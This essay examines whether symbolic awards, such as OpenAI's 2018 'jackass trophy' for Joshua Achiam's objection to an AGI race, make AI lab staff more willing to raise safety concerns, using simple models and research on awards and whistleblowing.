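# Do symbolic awards for safety dissent change how AI lab staff speak up?

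## The OpenAI trophy and how to tell real reporting from ritual

A symbolic award is recognition with little or no cash value, such as a trophy, a certificate, a pin or public thanks. Hospitals give such awards to staff who notice and report hazards, and a few government bodies, including the US State Department, give them to employees who object to official policy. The hope is that seeing a colleague honoured will make others more willing to speak up, but the organisation might hold a pleasant ceremony and change nothing. This matters especially to companies that build advanced AI, because their own staff are often the first who could notice that a system or a plan is dangerous. Nobody appears to have tested such an award at an AI developer, though OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has one well-known trophy in its history.

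### The jackass trophy

In February 2018 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who was leaving its board, came to an all-hands meeting attended by 50 or 60 people, nearly the whole staff. Sam Altman, now the chief executive, asked him a few questions and then opened the floor. The fullest account of what followed comes from Joshua Achiam, a researcher who had become a full-time employee in December 2017. He testified before a jury in Oakland, California, on 13 May 2026, in a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a means of enriching insiders.

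Musk told the staff that Tesla, his car company, planned to speed up its AI work and would be hiring from the same pool of engineers, which gave him a conflict of interest. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, which reported Achiam's testimony, Musk also said he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against Google's DeepMind laboratory. Both labs were pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, and Musk wanted to pursue it separately and move faster. Several of the safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race. Achiam told him that a race for AGI was an "unsafe proposition" because so much about the technology was still unknown. Achiam said Musk became defensive and called him a jackass.

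At the next all-hands meeting, colleagues gave Achiam a small trophy with a golden jackass on the base and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety." The American Bazaar (2026) reported that it came from Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival developer Anthropic, and David Luan.

Musk's version was less definite. According to The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission*, when his lawyer asked whether he had ever called an OpenAI employee a jackass, Musk said it was possible. He added that he did not lose his temper or yell, but that some language "gets people out of their comfort zone".

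OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show the jury the trophy because it undercut Musk's public image as a leading advocate of AI safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the witnesses talk about it but declined to admit it into evidence. Jurors would not see even a photograph of it unless Musk's side gave a reason to introduce it, according to techyes' *Here’s the jackass trophy that the jury didn’t get to see* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit the following week (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

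Eight years later, a joke between colleagues had become part of OpenAI's legal defence. A company can take credit for having once celebrated a dissenter, however it treats dissenters now. After telling the story, Achiam gave broadly supportive testimony about Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's commitment to safety. On cross-examination, he acknowledged that his equity in the company was worth more than $10 million. His account may still be true, but the main witness to the episode had a large financial interest in the side that called him.

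In September 2024 Altman put Achiam in charge of a new "mission alignment" team, meant to promote OpenAI's stated aim of making AGI benefit all of humanity. In October 2025 Achiam publicly criticised OpenAI after Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time staff, accused the company of using subpoenas to intimidate the nonprofit over a California AI safety law. OpenAI replied that subpoenas were a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit and that it had legitimate questions about Encode's funding. Posting in a personal capacity and at "possibly a risk to my whole career", Achiam wrote that the company should not make itself "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

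Within months OpenAI had disbanded Achiam's team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. He took the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By mid-August 2026 he had left, as had the head of safety systems and the head of ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The order of these events is weak evidence that one caused another, because OpenAI was replacing much of its senior leadership that summer, including its chief revenue officer, whose job wasn't related to safety.

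### Why the trophy settles so little

Seven years after his colleagues honoured him for challenging a founder as a new employee, Achiam was still willing to challenge people in power. This doesn't show that the trophy had an effect, because he and the safety staff who asked their questions ahead of him all confronted Musk before it existed. Perhaps he was already the kind of person who does this. To find out whether the trophy changed anything, someone would have had to track what the other 50 or so people in the room did over the following years and compare them with similar people who never saw anyone get a trophy.

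It also matters that the award came from colleagues and not from Musk. An employee deciding whether to object to a plan mostly wants to know how the person behind it will react, and colleagues' approval is weak evidence about that. Their approval may still help, since contempt from colleagues is one thing that keeps people quiet.

Musk was also on his way out. According to OpenAI, he had tried and failed to get more control of the organisation, so the people who stayed had little to lose by celebrating someone who stood up to him. He kept some leverage, since by his own testimony he went on funding OpenAI until 2020, but he was giving up his board seat, and the plan that alarmed Achiam was for Tesla. A trophy for defying Altman over a launch date, with Altman in the room and staying, would have been much harder to give, and staff would have learned much more from it. By the time of his 2025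 post, Achiam led a team and had a trophy for this very behaviour, yet he still thought that criticising his current employer might end his career. He may have been exaggerating for effect, but the post suggests he didn't feel protected.

### Hazard reports and dissent

Speaking up means raising a concern at work by any route, such as on a form, in an email or in a meeting. The term covers two acts that carry quite different risks. A hazard report identifies a fault or danger that no one in charge is defending. Dissent is an objection to a decision that someone with power over the speaker has made or wants.

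Suppose an engineer at an AI developer discovers that a supposedly sealed test environment has a working internet connection. When she tells her manager, she is reporting a hazard. The manager may be embarrassed, but nobody wanted the connection to be there, so thanking her is easy. A second engineer is dissenting when he says that a model should not be released on Thursday because the safety tests are unfinished, even though the chief executive has already announced that date. Thanking him sincerely might mean giving up the launch date.

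A hazard report can become dissent without any change in the technical facts. This happens if the first engineer adds that sealing the environment will take three weeks when the release is two weeks away. A company can honestly believe that it welcomes bad news, because nearly all the bad news it has rewarded was news that nobody minded hearing. So evidence from awards for hazard reports doesn't necessarily apply to dissent. The jackass trophy did reward dissent, but a mild form, because Musk was about to have little power over Achiam.

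Much of the evidence on hazard reports concerns near misses, which are errors or hazards that could have caused harm but did not. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial but notices before injecting it has had a near miss. Many hospitals call a reported near miss or unsafe condition a "good catch" because the name sounds like praise, while "error report" sounds like an accusation. Feedback here means telling the person who reported what was found and what was changed.

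Retaliation is harm to a person's job, pay, rating or standing because they spoke up. Dismissal is the visible form, but a lukewarm review or a dull new assignment also counts, and is far easier to deny. The risk is greatest under what might be called founder pressure, meaning pressure on staff from a founder or chief executive who sets the pace, controls careers and is hard to overrule. A founder can create this pressure without malice, just by caring a great deal about a deadline when no one else at the company can contradict them.

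Sceptics worry that awards will lead to ritual reporting, where reports or ceremonies increase while serious concerns, decisions and the treatment of dissenters stay the same.

### Why a count of reports is ambiguous

Organisations that start an award usually want to know whether it worked. The number of reports is the easiest measure to get, but it is a bad guide. Suppose a workplace has 1,000 near misses a year and staff report 100 of them. Management introduces an award, and the next year staff file 150 reports. At least four quite different sets of events could have produced that increase.

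| What happened | Near misses | Share reported | Trivial reports | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the award | 1,000 | 10% | 0 | 100 |
| Staff became more willing to report | 1,000 | 15% | 0 | 150 |
| The work became more dangerous | 1,500 | 10% | 0 | 150 |
| Staff padded the count | 1,000 | 10% | 50 | 150 |
| A little of each | 1,200 | 12% | 6 | 150 |

If *N* is the number of near misses, *p* the share that staff report and *T* the number of trivial reports, then the total number of reports is *R* = *pN* + *T*. Management sees only *R*. The award was supposed to raise *p*, but *R* also rises when *N* or *T* does, and a rise in *N* is a bad sign.

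A fall in the count is ambiguous too. If reports drop from 100 to 80, the workplace may have become safer, with near misses down from 1,000 to 800 and staff still reporting 10% of them. Or there may still be 1,000 near misses, with staff more frightened and reporting only 8%. If a manager always attributes a rise to candour and a fall to safety, no change in the count will ever look like bad news.

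### Five tests of real reporting

Five tests distinguish real reporting from ritual better than the raw count does. A scheme can pass the first and still be a ritual, but one that passes the last two has changed something important, even if the count stays the same.

1. Staff file more reports for the same exposure. Exposure is the amount of work in which something could go wrong: patient-days in a hospital, flights at an airline, perhaps training runs or product releases at an AI developer. Dividing by exposure removes the effect of a busier year, but not the effect of a more dangerous one. If managers cut staffing and near misses per shift rise by half, reports per shift will rise by half as well, with no gain in candour. The remedy is an independent count, in which observers or automatic logs record near misses and someone then checks how many of them reached the reporting system. This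 is expensive. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% reporting rate from a 15% one, by the usual statistical standard, auditors would need nearly 700 near misses from each period, or about two-thirds of everything that goes wrong in the invented workplace in a year.

2. The reports include more serious concerns, or concerns that management did not already know about. Suppose that 5 of the original 100 reports described something that could have killed a person, and that 5 of the later 150 do. The total has gone up by half and the part that matters has not moved. Whoever grades the reports should not be running the award, and ideally should not know which reports came before it and which after.

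3. More people report, and junior staff are among them. Fifty extra reports could all come from one keen employee who would like the pin. A wider spread is better evidence that ordinary staff have changed their minds about what they can safely say. Juniors matter because they are often closest to the work and have the least protection. Anonymous schemes make this test awkward, unless the form asks for rank or team and leaves out the name.

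4. Decisions change. A launch slips, a team rewrites a procedure, or an executive drops a plan. Dissenters are sometimes wrong, so they need not win every time, but if they never win then the organisation is collecting objections for some other purpose. Achiam's objection in 2018 would fail here: Musk went on to build a competitor, xAI. This is also the test that awards are least able to affect by themselves, since a trophy gives its holder no authority over anything.

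5. Dissenters fare no worse afterwards than similar colleagues who kept quiet. The comparison should cover ratings, pay, promotions and assignments as well as dismissals, and it should run for several years, because retaliation can be slow. It also needs a reasonable number of people on each side. Achiam challenged a founder and later got a team to lead. He then criticised the company, lost the team within months, received a grander title and was gone by the following summer. A friendly observer could tell that as a story of tolerance and a hostile one as a story of gradual punishment, and with only one career to look at there is no way to say which of them is right.

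## Why an award might encourage or discourage speaking up

Whether an award to one person makes others more willing to speak up depends on what they think they could achieve and what they might lose. Ethan Burris and Jim Detert, professors who study silence at work, call weighing these possible gains and losses "voice calculus", according to Greater Good Magazine's *How to Make It Safe for People to Speak Up at Work* (2023).

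### A decision rule

In a simple version of this calculus, a person speaks up if

*pV* + *A* > *qL*

Here *p* is the chance that speaking up changes the decision (earlier it was the share of near misses that staff report), *V* is the most the speaker would pay of their own money to change the decision, *A* is the value of the award, *q* is the chance of retaliation, and *L* is the loss if retaliation happens. *V*, *A* and *L* are in dollars.

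Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants to object to a launch date. He would pay $100,000 to have it moved and thinks an objection has a 10% chance of moving it, so *pV* is $10,000. He also holds $1 million of company equity that he would lose if the chief executive forced him out, and he puts the chance of that at 2%. His expected loss is $20,000, so he keeps quiet. A plaque that he values at $200 would not change his decision, because it would only raise the risk below which he would speak up from 1% to 1.02%. An award would have to be worth about $10,000 to him to close the gap, which is too much to count as symbolic.

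Now suppose he sees a colleague honoured for a similar objection and concludes that the real risk is 0.5%. His expected loss drops by $15,000, to $5,000, and he speaks up. That drop is 75 times the value of the plaque, which went to his colleague. An award for dissent can therefore have a large effect by giving staff information about the leader, even though it has almost no effect as payment.

For minor hazards, by contrast, even a $200 plaque can be the biggest factor in the decision to report, because reporting something like a frayed cable carries hardly any risk. An award scheme could easily bring in many more of these reports without producing any objections to a launch.

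### Fear and futility

People can keep quiet out of fear, when *qL* is large, or out of a sense of futility, when *pV* is small. Reducing one doesn't necessarily reduce the other. If the engineer believes that the risk is only 0.5% but that his chance of moving the date is 1%, he is no longer very afraid, but he still says nothing, because speaking up is worth $1,200 to him, including the plaque, against an expected loss of $5,000.

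Fear and futility are both common reasons for staying silent. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise something important with a boss. When asked why, 12 people mentioned the fear of a label such as "troublemaker", 11 mentioned damaged relationships, 10 futility and 9 retaliation. The differences are so small that the order means very little.

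In larger surveys, futility is a more common reason for silence than fear. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015) reproduces figures from the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, in which 26% of respondents had withheld problems or ideas because speaking up seemed futile and 20% because they feared the consequences. In one multinational, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear. But these figures include many everyday suggestions, and fear probably matters more when the subject is a founder's favourite project. Consistent with this, Morrison's research review *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014) cites a finding that feeling safe is more closely tied to raising problems than to offering suggestions.

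People who speak up a lot are only slightly less likely to be withholding something. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between speaking up and withholding. Speaking up was more closely related to whether people thought they had any impact, and withholding to whether they felt safe. The researchers found the same pattern when they followed a panel of employees for six months. An award could therefore lead to more suggestions while people still withhold the most dangerous concerns.

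Coworkers can influence the labels that Milliken and colleagues' interviewees feared. The jackass trophy turned one such label into a compliment. That reduces the social part of *L* but does not change the equity part.

The rule also assumes that people calculate, which they often don't. Milliken and colleagues compared the choice to weighing expected gains and losses, but warned that this leaves out emotion, because frightened people more readily recall whatever confirms their fear and so overestimate the danger. Other people stay silent without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of the beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or improper, and found that these beliefs helped to predict silence beyond what other explanations could. In a passage that appears in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths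 shut*, they describe a reluctance that feels less like fear than like "a sense of inappropriateness". A public award may have its best chance of working on people who hold such beliefs, because a new employee who assumes that juniors don't question founders can learn from one ceremony that a junior did and was applauded for it.

### When staff should believe an award

If an award works as information, staff have to decide how far to trust it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, that depends on how much more likely the evidence is when the belief is true than when it is false.

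Suppose 100 of 200 leaders tolerate dissent and the other 100 do not. Staff can't tell which kind they have, so they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that their leader is tolerant. Sixty of the tolerant leaders give an award for speaking up, and so do 50 of the intolerant ones, because awards are easy to give and look good. Of the 110 leaders who give awards, 60 are tolerant, so seeing an award raises the chance that a leader is tolerant from 50% to about 55%.

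Now suppose the leader gives the award and also delays a launch because of what the dissenter said. A delay sets the lab back, so even tolerant leaders do both only 30% of the time, and intolerant leaders only 3%. Among 100 leaders of each type, 33 would do both, and 30 of those (about 91%) would be tolerant.

Suppose the engineer's risk of retaliation is 0.5% under a tolerant leader and 3.5% under an intolerant one, which averages to the 2% he started with.

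| What staff see | Belief that the leader is tolerant | Chance of retaliation | Expected loss on $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 2.0% | $20,000 |
| An award | 55% | 1.9% | $18,600 |
| An award and a delayed launch | 91% | 0.8% | $7,700 |

The engineer will speak up only if his expected loss is below $10,200, so the award alone doesn't get him to speak, but the delayed launch does. The delay should also raise *p*, since he has now seen an objection succeed.

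These percentages are all invented, and the result depends heavily on staff's starting estimate. If staff have seen a dissenter leave on bad terms and put the chance of a tolerant leader at 10%, the award alone raises it to 12%, and the delayed launch alone raises it to 53%. If intolerant leaders push out dissenters ten times as often as tolerant ones do, one such departure later on lowers the estimate from 91% back to 50%.

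Repeating the ceremony every year adds little evidence that a leader is sincere, because a leader who gave the first award for show would be willing to give the next nine too. Ten independent pieces of evidence as weak as the first award would raise a 50% belief in the leader's sincerity to 86%, but ten annual ceremonies would raise it less because they are not independent.

Frey and Gallus (2014), in *Awards are a Special Kind of Signal*, analysed awards as signals that can fail under some conditions. In *Awards*, a review of the field, Gallus, Campbell and Gneezy (2025) expect an award to be a stronger social signal when it is credible and carries more "news". They mainly discuss what an award reveals about the person who wins it, but the same reasoning applies to what it reveals about the person who gives it.

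A chief executive may sincerely welcome dissent while a team lead two levels down does not. An award from the chief executive is therefore little evidence of how the manager who writes an engineer's performance review will react to dissent. Cambridge Judge Business School (2016) described an ongoing study of 138 pairs of co-workers in Belgium, which found that employees whose co-workers saw them as resisting their supervisors constructively were more likely to report ridicule, rudeness or the silent treatment from those supervisors. The study doesn't establish which came first, because abusive supervisors may provoke resistance as well as punish it.

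### How an award can backfire

A reward can discourage people who speak up because they think it is right. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models people who care about a cause, about material gain and about appearing principled, both to others and to themselves. Observers see only the act and have to guess the motive. Once there is a reward, some people act to get it, so the act becomes weaker evidence of principle, and those who wanted to look principled lose part of their reason to act. Economists call this crowding out. If people care enough about their image, a bigger reward can reduce the total amount of good behaviour over some range of rewards.

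Bénabou and Tirole found a similar effect for praise, so it applies to trophies too. When an act gets more publicity, observers attribute more of it to a wish for attention. In one version of the model, the incentive from public image grows only as the cube root of publicity, so eight times the publicity only doubles the incentive. This makes *A* in the decision rule smaller than it looks, and possibly negative.

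Crowding out is probably a bigger danger for hazard reports than for serious dissent. Colleagues might well suspect that someone who files 30 reports in a month wants the pin, but they won't think that an engineer risked $1 million of equity to get a plaque.

If the award goes to whoever files the most reports, staff who want the pin may also pad their count with trivial ones. Judging reports by quality avoids this but gives the judges power. If the chief executive picks the winners, staff may learn which kinds of dissent the chief executive likes, and some subjects will never win. *What You Still Can’t Say at Work*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes "deep rules" about what employees cannot say even in places that seem open. One of its examples is "I think we're growing and making enough money right now." At a company racing to build AGI, the argument for slowing down could easily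 fall under such a rule, and the prize could go every year to a well-argued complaint about a less sensitive subject, such as test coverage.

An award can also make speaking up look exceptional. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish "admirable" acts, which few people do and which bring honour, from "respectable" ones, which nearly everyone does and which bring shame on those who don't. They conclude that material incentives are better at strengthening the respectable kind. An AI developer presumably wants reporting an unfinished safety test to be respectable in this sense. If one person on a staff of 500 receives a prize for bravery each year, the others may reasonably infer that keeping quiet is normal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* reports that the more courageous people consider an act at work, the less often it happens. This doesn't prove that praising courage makes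 it rarer, since people presumably call an act courageous because it is risky, and avoid it for the same reason.

Awards can also cause envy, which Frey and Gallus (2021), in *Awards*, name as one way corporate awards go wrong. Gallus and colleagues describe a study of an employee-of-the-year award in which losing nominees became less likely to collaborate with the winners, especially winners in their own team. With an award for safety dissent, someone who had raised the winner's concern six months earlier and got no thanks would have even more reason to be annoyed.

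Finally, an award can expose the person who spoke up. An employee may report a fault on the understanding that only two people will know, then learn that a committee wants to give her a certificate in front of the whole company. If she accepts, her manager will learn that she went over his head, and even if she declines, the committee will still know her name. A public award can also hurt whoever made the mistake. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews, 20% of participants said they had kept quiet partly to avoid harming someone else, and one woman worried that her boss would feel she was "snitching on him".

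### Ceremony without change

Even an award that avoids these problems may have no connection to how the company makes decisions. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why this might be common. Many organisations need to look like a proper organisation of their kind to get money and trust, so they adopt the programmes and procedures that outsiders expect. Following these strictly would often make the work less efficient, but an organisation that abandoned them would lose legitimacy. It therefore keeps them for show and lets the work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling lasts only if nobody looks closely, so such organisations avoid measuring results. Hospitals, they wrote, "try to ignore information on cure rates".

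Meyer and Rowan expected this most where outsiders have trouble judging the product. An education, for example, is much harder for customers to inspect than a car. An AI developer's openness to dissent is also hard to judge. An investor, a regulator or a job candidate can't easily tell whether an engineer's objection would delay a launch, but any of them can see a prize. If the theory applies, the company will publicise the award and keep no record of what became of the winners' objections or careers. This can happen even if everyone at the ceremony is sincere. Meyer and Rowan offered a theory with examples, though, and didn't measure how often ceremonies are empty.

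Defenders of awards can reply that ceremonies slowly change what people regard as normal. Meyer and Rowan partly support this reply. They thought public displays of good faith were more than a façade, because people who take part also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". A chief executive who has praised dissent in front of the whole staff will look like a hypocrite if he punishes the next dissenter, so his praise may reduce the real risk of retaliation as well as the perceived one. But the backstage work Meyer and Rowan describe also includes sparing the organisation public embarrassment, and in a company with a safety problem that could mean privately persuading a dissenter to drop the concern.

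A better argument for the defenders is that speaking up gets safer as more people do it. Suppose a leader would punish two objectors a year, however many there were. With 100 objectors the risk to each is 2%, and with 400 it is 0.5%. The engineer with $1 million at stake will object only if he expects at least about 200 people to do so. If his colleagues reason the same way, most people could end up speaking up or most could end up keeping quiet under the same leader, and an award that changed what people expected of each other might move the company from one state to the other. Bénabou and Tirole reach a similar result through honour and shame. When shame is the stronger motive, several norms can each sustain themselves, and a small incentive can have a large effect. Their example is a $50 bonus at Continental Airlines that depended on the whole company's performance for the month.

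Slow change is possible, but time can also work against an award. *What You Still Can’t Say at Work* warns that leaders who ask for candour and then do nothing with it confirm that speaking up is futile and make people less willing to do it next time. Each year that the company gives the award but launches on schedule despite the dissent, staff have another reason to lower their estimate of *p*. A company counting on gradual change should therefore decide in advance how long it will wait and which decisions it expects to see change, because otherwise its leaders can always say that the culture needs another year.

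## Experiments on awards and on rewards for reporting

In theory, awards could help or hurt, so the question needs experiments. Researchers have given awards to some office workers, schoolchildren and Wikipedia editors but not to others, and compared what happened next. A few have also tested rewards for reporting wrongdoing. Few of these experiments measured what the winner's peers did after seeing the award given, which would be the most useful thing to know about an award meant to encourage speaking up.

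### Awards for ordinary work

Even a very cheap award can raise performance. In *Getting More Work for Nothing?*, Kosfeld and Neckermann (2011) worked with an international non-governmental organisation and hired students for a database project. They offered one group a congratulatory card with no cash value for the best performance, and the award raised performance by about 12% on average. Students in that group knew about the award in advance and could compete for it. In a reporting scheme, such competition could lead to the padding described earlier.

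*Employee Recognition and Performance* (Bradler, Dur and colleagues, 2016) came closer to measuring the effect on onlookers. The researchers hired more than 300 people for three hours of data entry and, after two hours, unexpectedly gave public recognition to workers in some randomly chosen groups. Performance in those groups then rose substantially, especially when only the best performers had been recognised, and most of the improvement came from workers who had received no recognition. The researchers think that workers who learned they were behind tried to catch up because they wanted to conform. This is good evidence that honouring one person can change how others behave. But these workers already knew that their employer wanted faster typing and that typing faster was safe, whereas AI lab staff may be unsure whether dissent is wanted or safe.

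The effect of a symbolic award can also last. For *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) worked with respected editors of the German-language Wikipedia to create an award for newcomers called the "Edelweiss with Star". Each month for 11 months, she screened out vandals and advertisers and chose 150 of the roughly 370 remaining newcomers at random. The winners got a small picture on the page where other editors leave them messages, and their pseudonyms went on an official list. Of the 1,617 winners in the final data, 42% were active in the following month, compared with 35% of the 2,390 newcomers who got no award. Winners were still more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters.

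According to Gallus, Wikipedia newcomers are more likely to be warned than welcomed, and other editors often delete their work, so they have good reason to doubt that anyone wants their next contribution. A junior employee who has just raised a first concern may have similar doubts, and a sincere thank-you might persuade them to raise a second. However, the Wikipedia editors used pseudonyms and had no manager who could punish them. Gallus also wanted newcomers who did not receive the award to be unaware that it existed, so that disappointment would not distort the comparison. The experiment therefore did not test how an award affects onlookers.

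Recognition may add less when people already think their work is important. In a field experiment, Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2014) told half of the workers that their job was important and the other half that it was of no relevance. The workers who were told it was important put in more effort. In the published version, Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) found that money increased effort however meaningful the job seemed, but that meaning and recognition each added less when the other was present. Safety researchers at an AI developer presumably think their work matters a great deal, so if the same pattern holds for them, a trophy would motivate them less than it would most people.

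### Awards that misfired

Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016), in *Motivational Spillovers from Awards*, studied an attendance award at one of five industrial laundry plants. Workers with perfect attendance received recognition and a chance to win a gift card. The company introduced the award at a single plant rather than running a randomised experiment, so the conclusions depend on the other four plants showing what would have happened there without it. Some workers gamed the rules by being punctual only while they could still win, or by calling in sick when they would otherwise have been late. Workers who already had perfect attendance or high productivity before the award became 6–8% less productive, and the award reduced the plant's overall productivity by 1.4%. An award for speaking up could similarly discourage people who already raise concerns without one.

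Robinson, Gallus and colleagues (2021), in *The Demotivating Effect (and Unintended Message) of Awards*, ran a randomised experiment with 15,329 American school students. They told some students in advance that they could earn an award for perfect attendance, and gave others a surprise award for past perfect attendance. On average, the announced award did not improve attendance, and the surprise award reduced it. In follow-up surveys, the researchers found signs that the awards had led students to think that perfect attendance was neither normal nor expected. Winners could conclude that they had already done more than the school wanted and that they could miss a day.

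This seems to contradict the Wikipedia result, because both experiments gave people surprise awards for things they had already done. The most likely explanation is that school is compulsory and editing Wikipedia is not. An award for doing something compulsory suggests that many people don't do it, whereas someone who gets an award for a voluntary contribution mostly learns that somebody wanted it. Reporting a hazard could be like either one. If a company has told all its staff that reporting is part of the job, a prize for it may weaken that message, but if new employees don't know whether anyone wants their reports, the same prize might reassure them.

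### Money and approval for whistleblowers

For *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo had 471 students in California play a laboratory game about reporting a manager who breaks the law. Each firm consisted of three students, a manager and two employees, and six other students played the public. The members of each firm began by solving problems for shared earnings, which was meant to create some loyalty between them. The manager could then increase the firm's profits by "breaking the law", which cost each member of the public $1. Employees shared in these profits. Each employee said in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

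Butler and colleagues assigned the roles at random and varied three conditions across 27 sessions: whether an employee who reported received $5, for a net gain of $2.50; whether members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling, neutral or frowning face; and whether the public knew that the manager's offence cost them money or only that there had been an offence. The table gives the share of employees willing to report in each of the eight combinations.

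| Did the public know it was harmed? | Could the public send faces? | No reward | $5 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Approval alone did not increase reporting. When the public knew about the harm and there was no reward, 5 of 28 employees (18%) were willing to report if they could receive faces, compared with 5 of 22 (23%) if they could not. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 18, so a useful benefit is still possible.

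Approval did seem to help when it came with money. When employees were offered the $5 reward and the public knew about the harm, the chance of receiving faces from the public raised willingness to report from 21% to 57%. Butler and colleagues had worried that payment would instead spoil the honour by making the person who reported look like a greedy snitch rather than a hero. Oddly, the reward had no effect when the public knew about the harm but could not send faces, although it had large effects in the other three comparisons. Each combination had only 20 to 34 employees, so any single result is weak evidence.

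When the public did not know it had been harmed, the chance of being judged made employees less willing to report, by about 15 points on average. They probably expected people to think them disloyal, since no one seemed to have been harmed. Many of the dangers that worry AI safety staff are hard for colleagues to see, while everyone who owns shares can see the cost of a delayed launch. A public award that named the dissenter without explaining the danger might therefore expose them to disapproval.

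The game left out most of what makes whistleblowing frightening. The students would not have to work together the next day, and neither the manager nor the other employee could send a face or affect anyone's career. Employees also decided whether to report before they knew whether the manager had broken the law, and a report took effect in only 3 of 103 firms. Butler and colleagues suggest that their results could guide internal reporting schemes in which top management wants to find out about misconduct by managers lower down, but they warn that if top management is behind the misconduct, it may use the scheme to cover it up. An AI developer's staff would have the same worry about an award run by the founder whose decisions they want to challenge.

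Outside laboratory experiments, the rewards that seem to work are substantial payments. Under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, a successful whistleblower can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. Butler and colleagues cite a calculation that employees exposed 41% of corporate frauds in sectors where the law applies, compared with 14% in other sectors. Because the industries differ, the reward may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is consistent with the earlier example of the engineer, who would have needed much more than a symbolic award.

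### Reporting colleagues in Afghan schools

Rewards can backfire when a report would hurt someone the reporter knows. For *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2021) ran a field experiment with 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's education ministry at 151 schools, where inspectors making unannounced visits found about 18% of staff absent. In a confidential phone survey, he asked employees which colleagues had been absent. He offered some employees, chosen at random, money for each absent colleague they named. He also randomly varied what employees were told about how their answers would be used. Some were told the answers were only for research, and others that the ministry might see them and penalise the absentees.

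| What employees heard about their answers | Named someone, no reward | Named someone, with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only for research | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| The ministry might act on them | 15.2% | 10.4% |

Money nearly doubled reporting when a report could not harm anyone, but reduced it by about a third when a report could. In later interviews, 58% of employees approved of reporting absent colleagues for no reward, but 69% had reservations about doing it for pay, mostly because they thought it was immoral to inform on others for a reward. A trophy might cause less disgust than cash, but it could still look like a prize for getting a colleague into trouble, especially if the report was about one person's mistake rather than a fault in a machine.

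The first column of this table may be more useful to a company than the second. Without any reward, employees were more than twice as likely to name someone when they thought the ministry might act on what they said. Fiorin concludes that many of them wanted to reduce absence and were not just answering a researcher's questions. This suggests that people are more willing to speak up when it might achieve something, and an employer can offer them that chance without giving an award.

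Fiorin also found that 75% of employees thought they might face problems if they reported an absence, even though the survey was confidential. These employees were about 8 percentage points less likely to report than the rest, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Offering a reward did not change how risky employees thought it was to report. An award for dissent would have to lower that perceived risk to have much effect. A cash offer from a ministry is different from public praise by a chief executive, but people evidently don't assume they are safe just because someone in authority offers a reward.

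In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017, *Whistle-Blower Protection*) found that easily obtained protection from retaliation led to more truthful reports but also to more fraudulent ones. The fraudulent reports reduced prosecutors' incentive to investigate. A company that made reporting both safe and prestigious could have a similar problem, and might need to spend more on checking reports than on the awards.

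### Rewarding construction sites for controlling hazards

Some employers reward workers when few injuries are recorded. This gives injured workers a reason to keep quiet, because they and their colleagues would lose the reward. Sparer, Catalano and colleagues tested B-SAFE, a programme that rewarded the control of hazards instead (*Improving safety climate through a communication and recognition program for construction*, 2016). They recruited eight building sites around Boston in four pairs, each pair from the same contractor or owner, and randomly chose one site in each pair to use B-SAFE for four to six months. The other sites kept their normal safety programmes.

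At the B-SAFE sites, a safety manager walked round regularly and recorded safe and unsafe conditions. The researchers turned these observations into a weekly score, the weighted percentage that were safe. Posters displayed the scores for the site and for each subcontractor, and foremen received a detailed report of the observations. If the site beat its monthly target of around 95%, everyone got a catered lunch and entered a raffle for a parking pass or a petrol voucher. For a site with 75 workers, the researchers estimated the cost of five months at $3,055 plus an hour of staff time a week.

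The main outcome was "safety climate", meaning what workers think their site really rewards and supports when safety competes with goals such as productivity. Workers' answers to five questions gave a score from 0 to 50. The average rose by 0.5 points at the B-SAFE sites, from 42.0 to 42.5, and fell by 0.8 points at the others. After adjusting for differences between the sites and their workers, Sparer and colleagues estimated an effect of 1.64 points. If the programme had done nothing, a difference at least that large would have had a 1% probability. The standard deviation of individual workers' scores was about 7 points, so the effect is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call small.

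In all four pairs, the B-SAFE site did better than its partner, by 0.7 to 3.0 points, which makes the result more convincing than the size of the effect might suggest. But the B-SAFE sites started with lower scores on average, and low scores tend to rise on their own. The trial also covered only workers who stayed long enough to answer a second survey, and the final sample included 615 of the 1,289 who completed the first.

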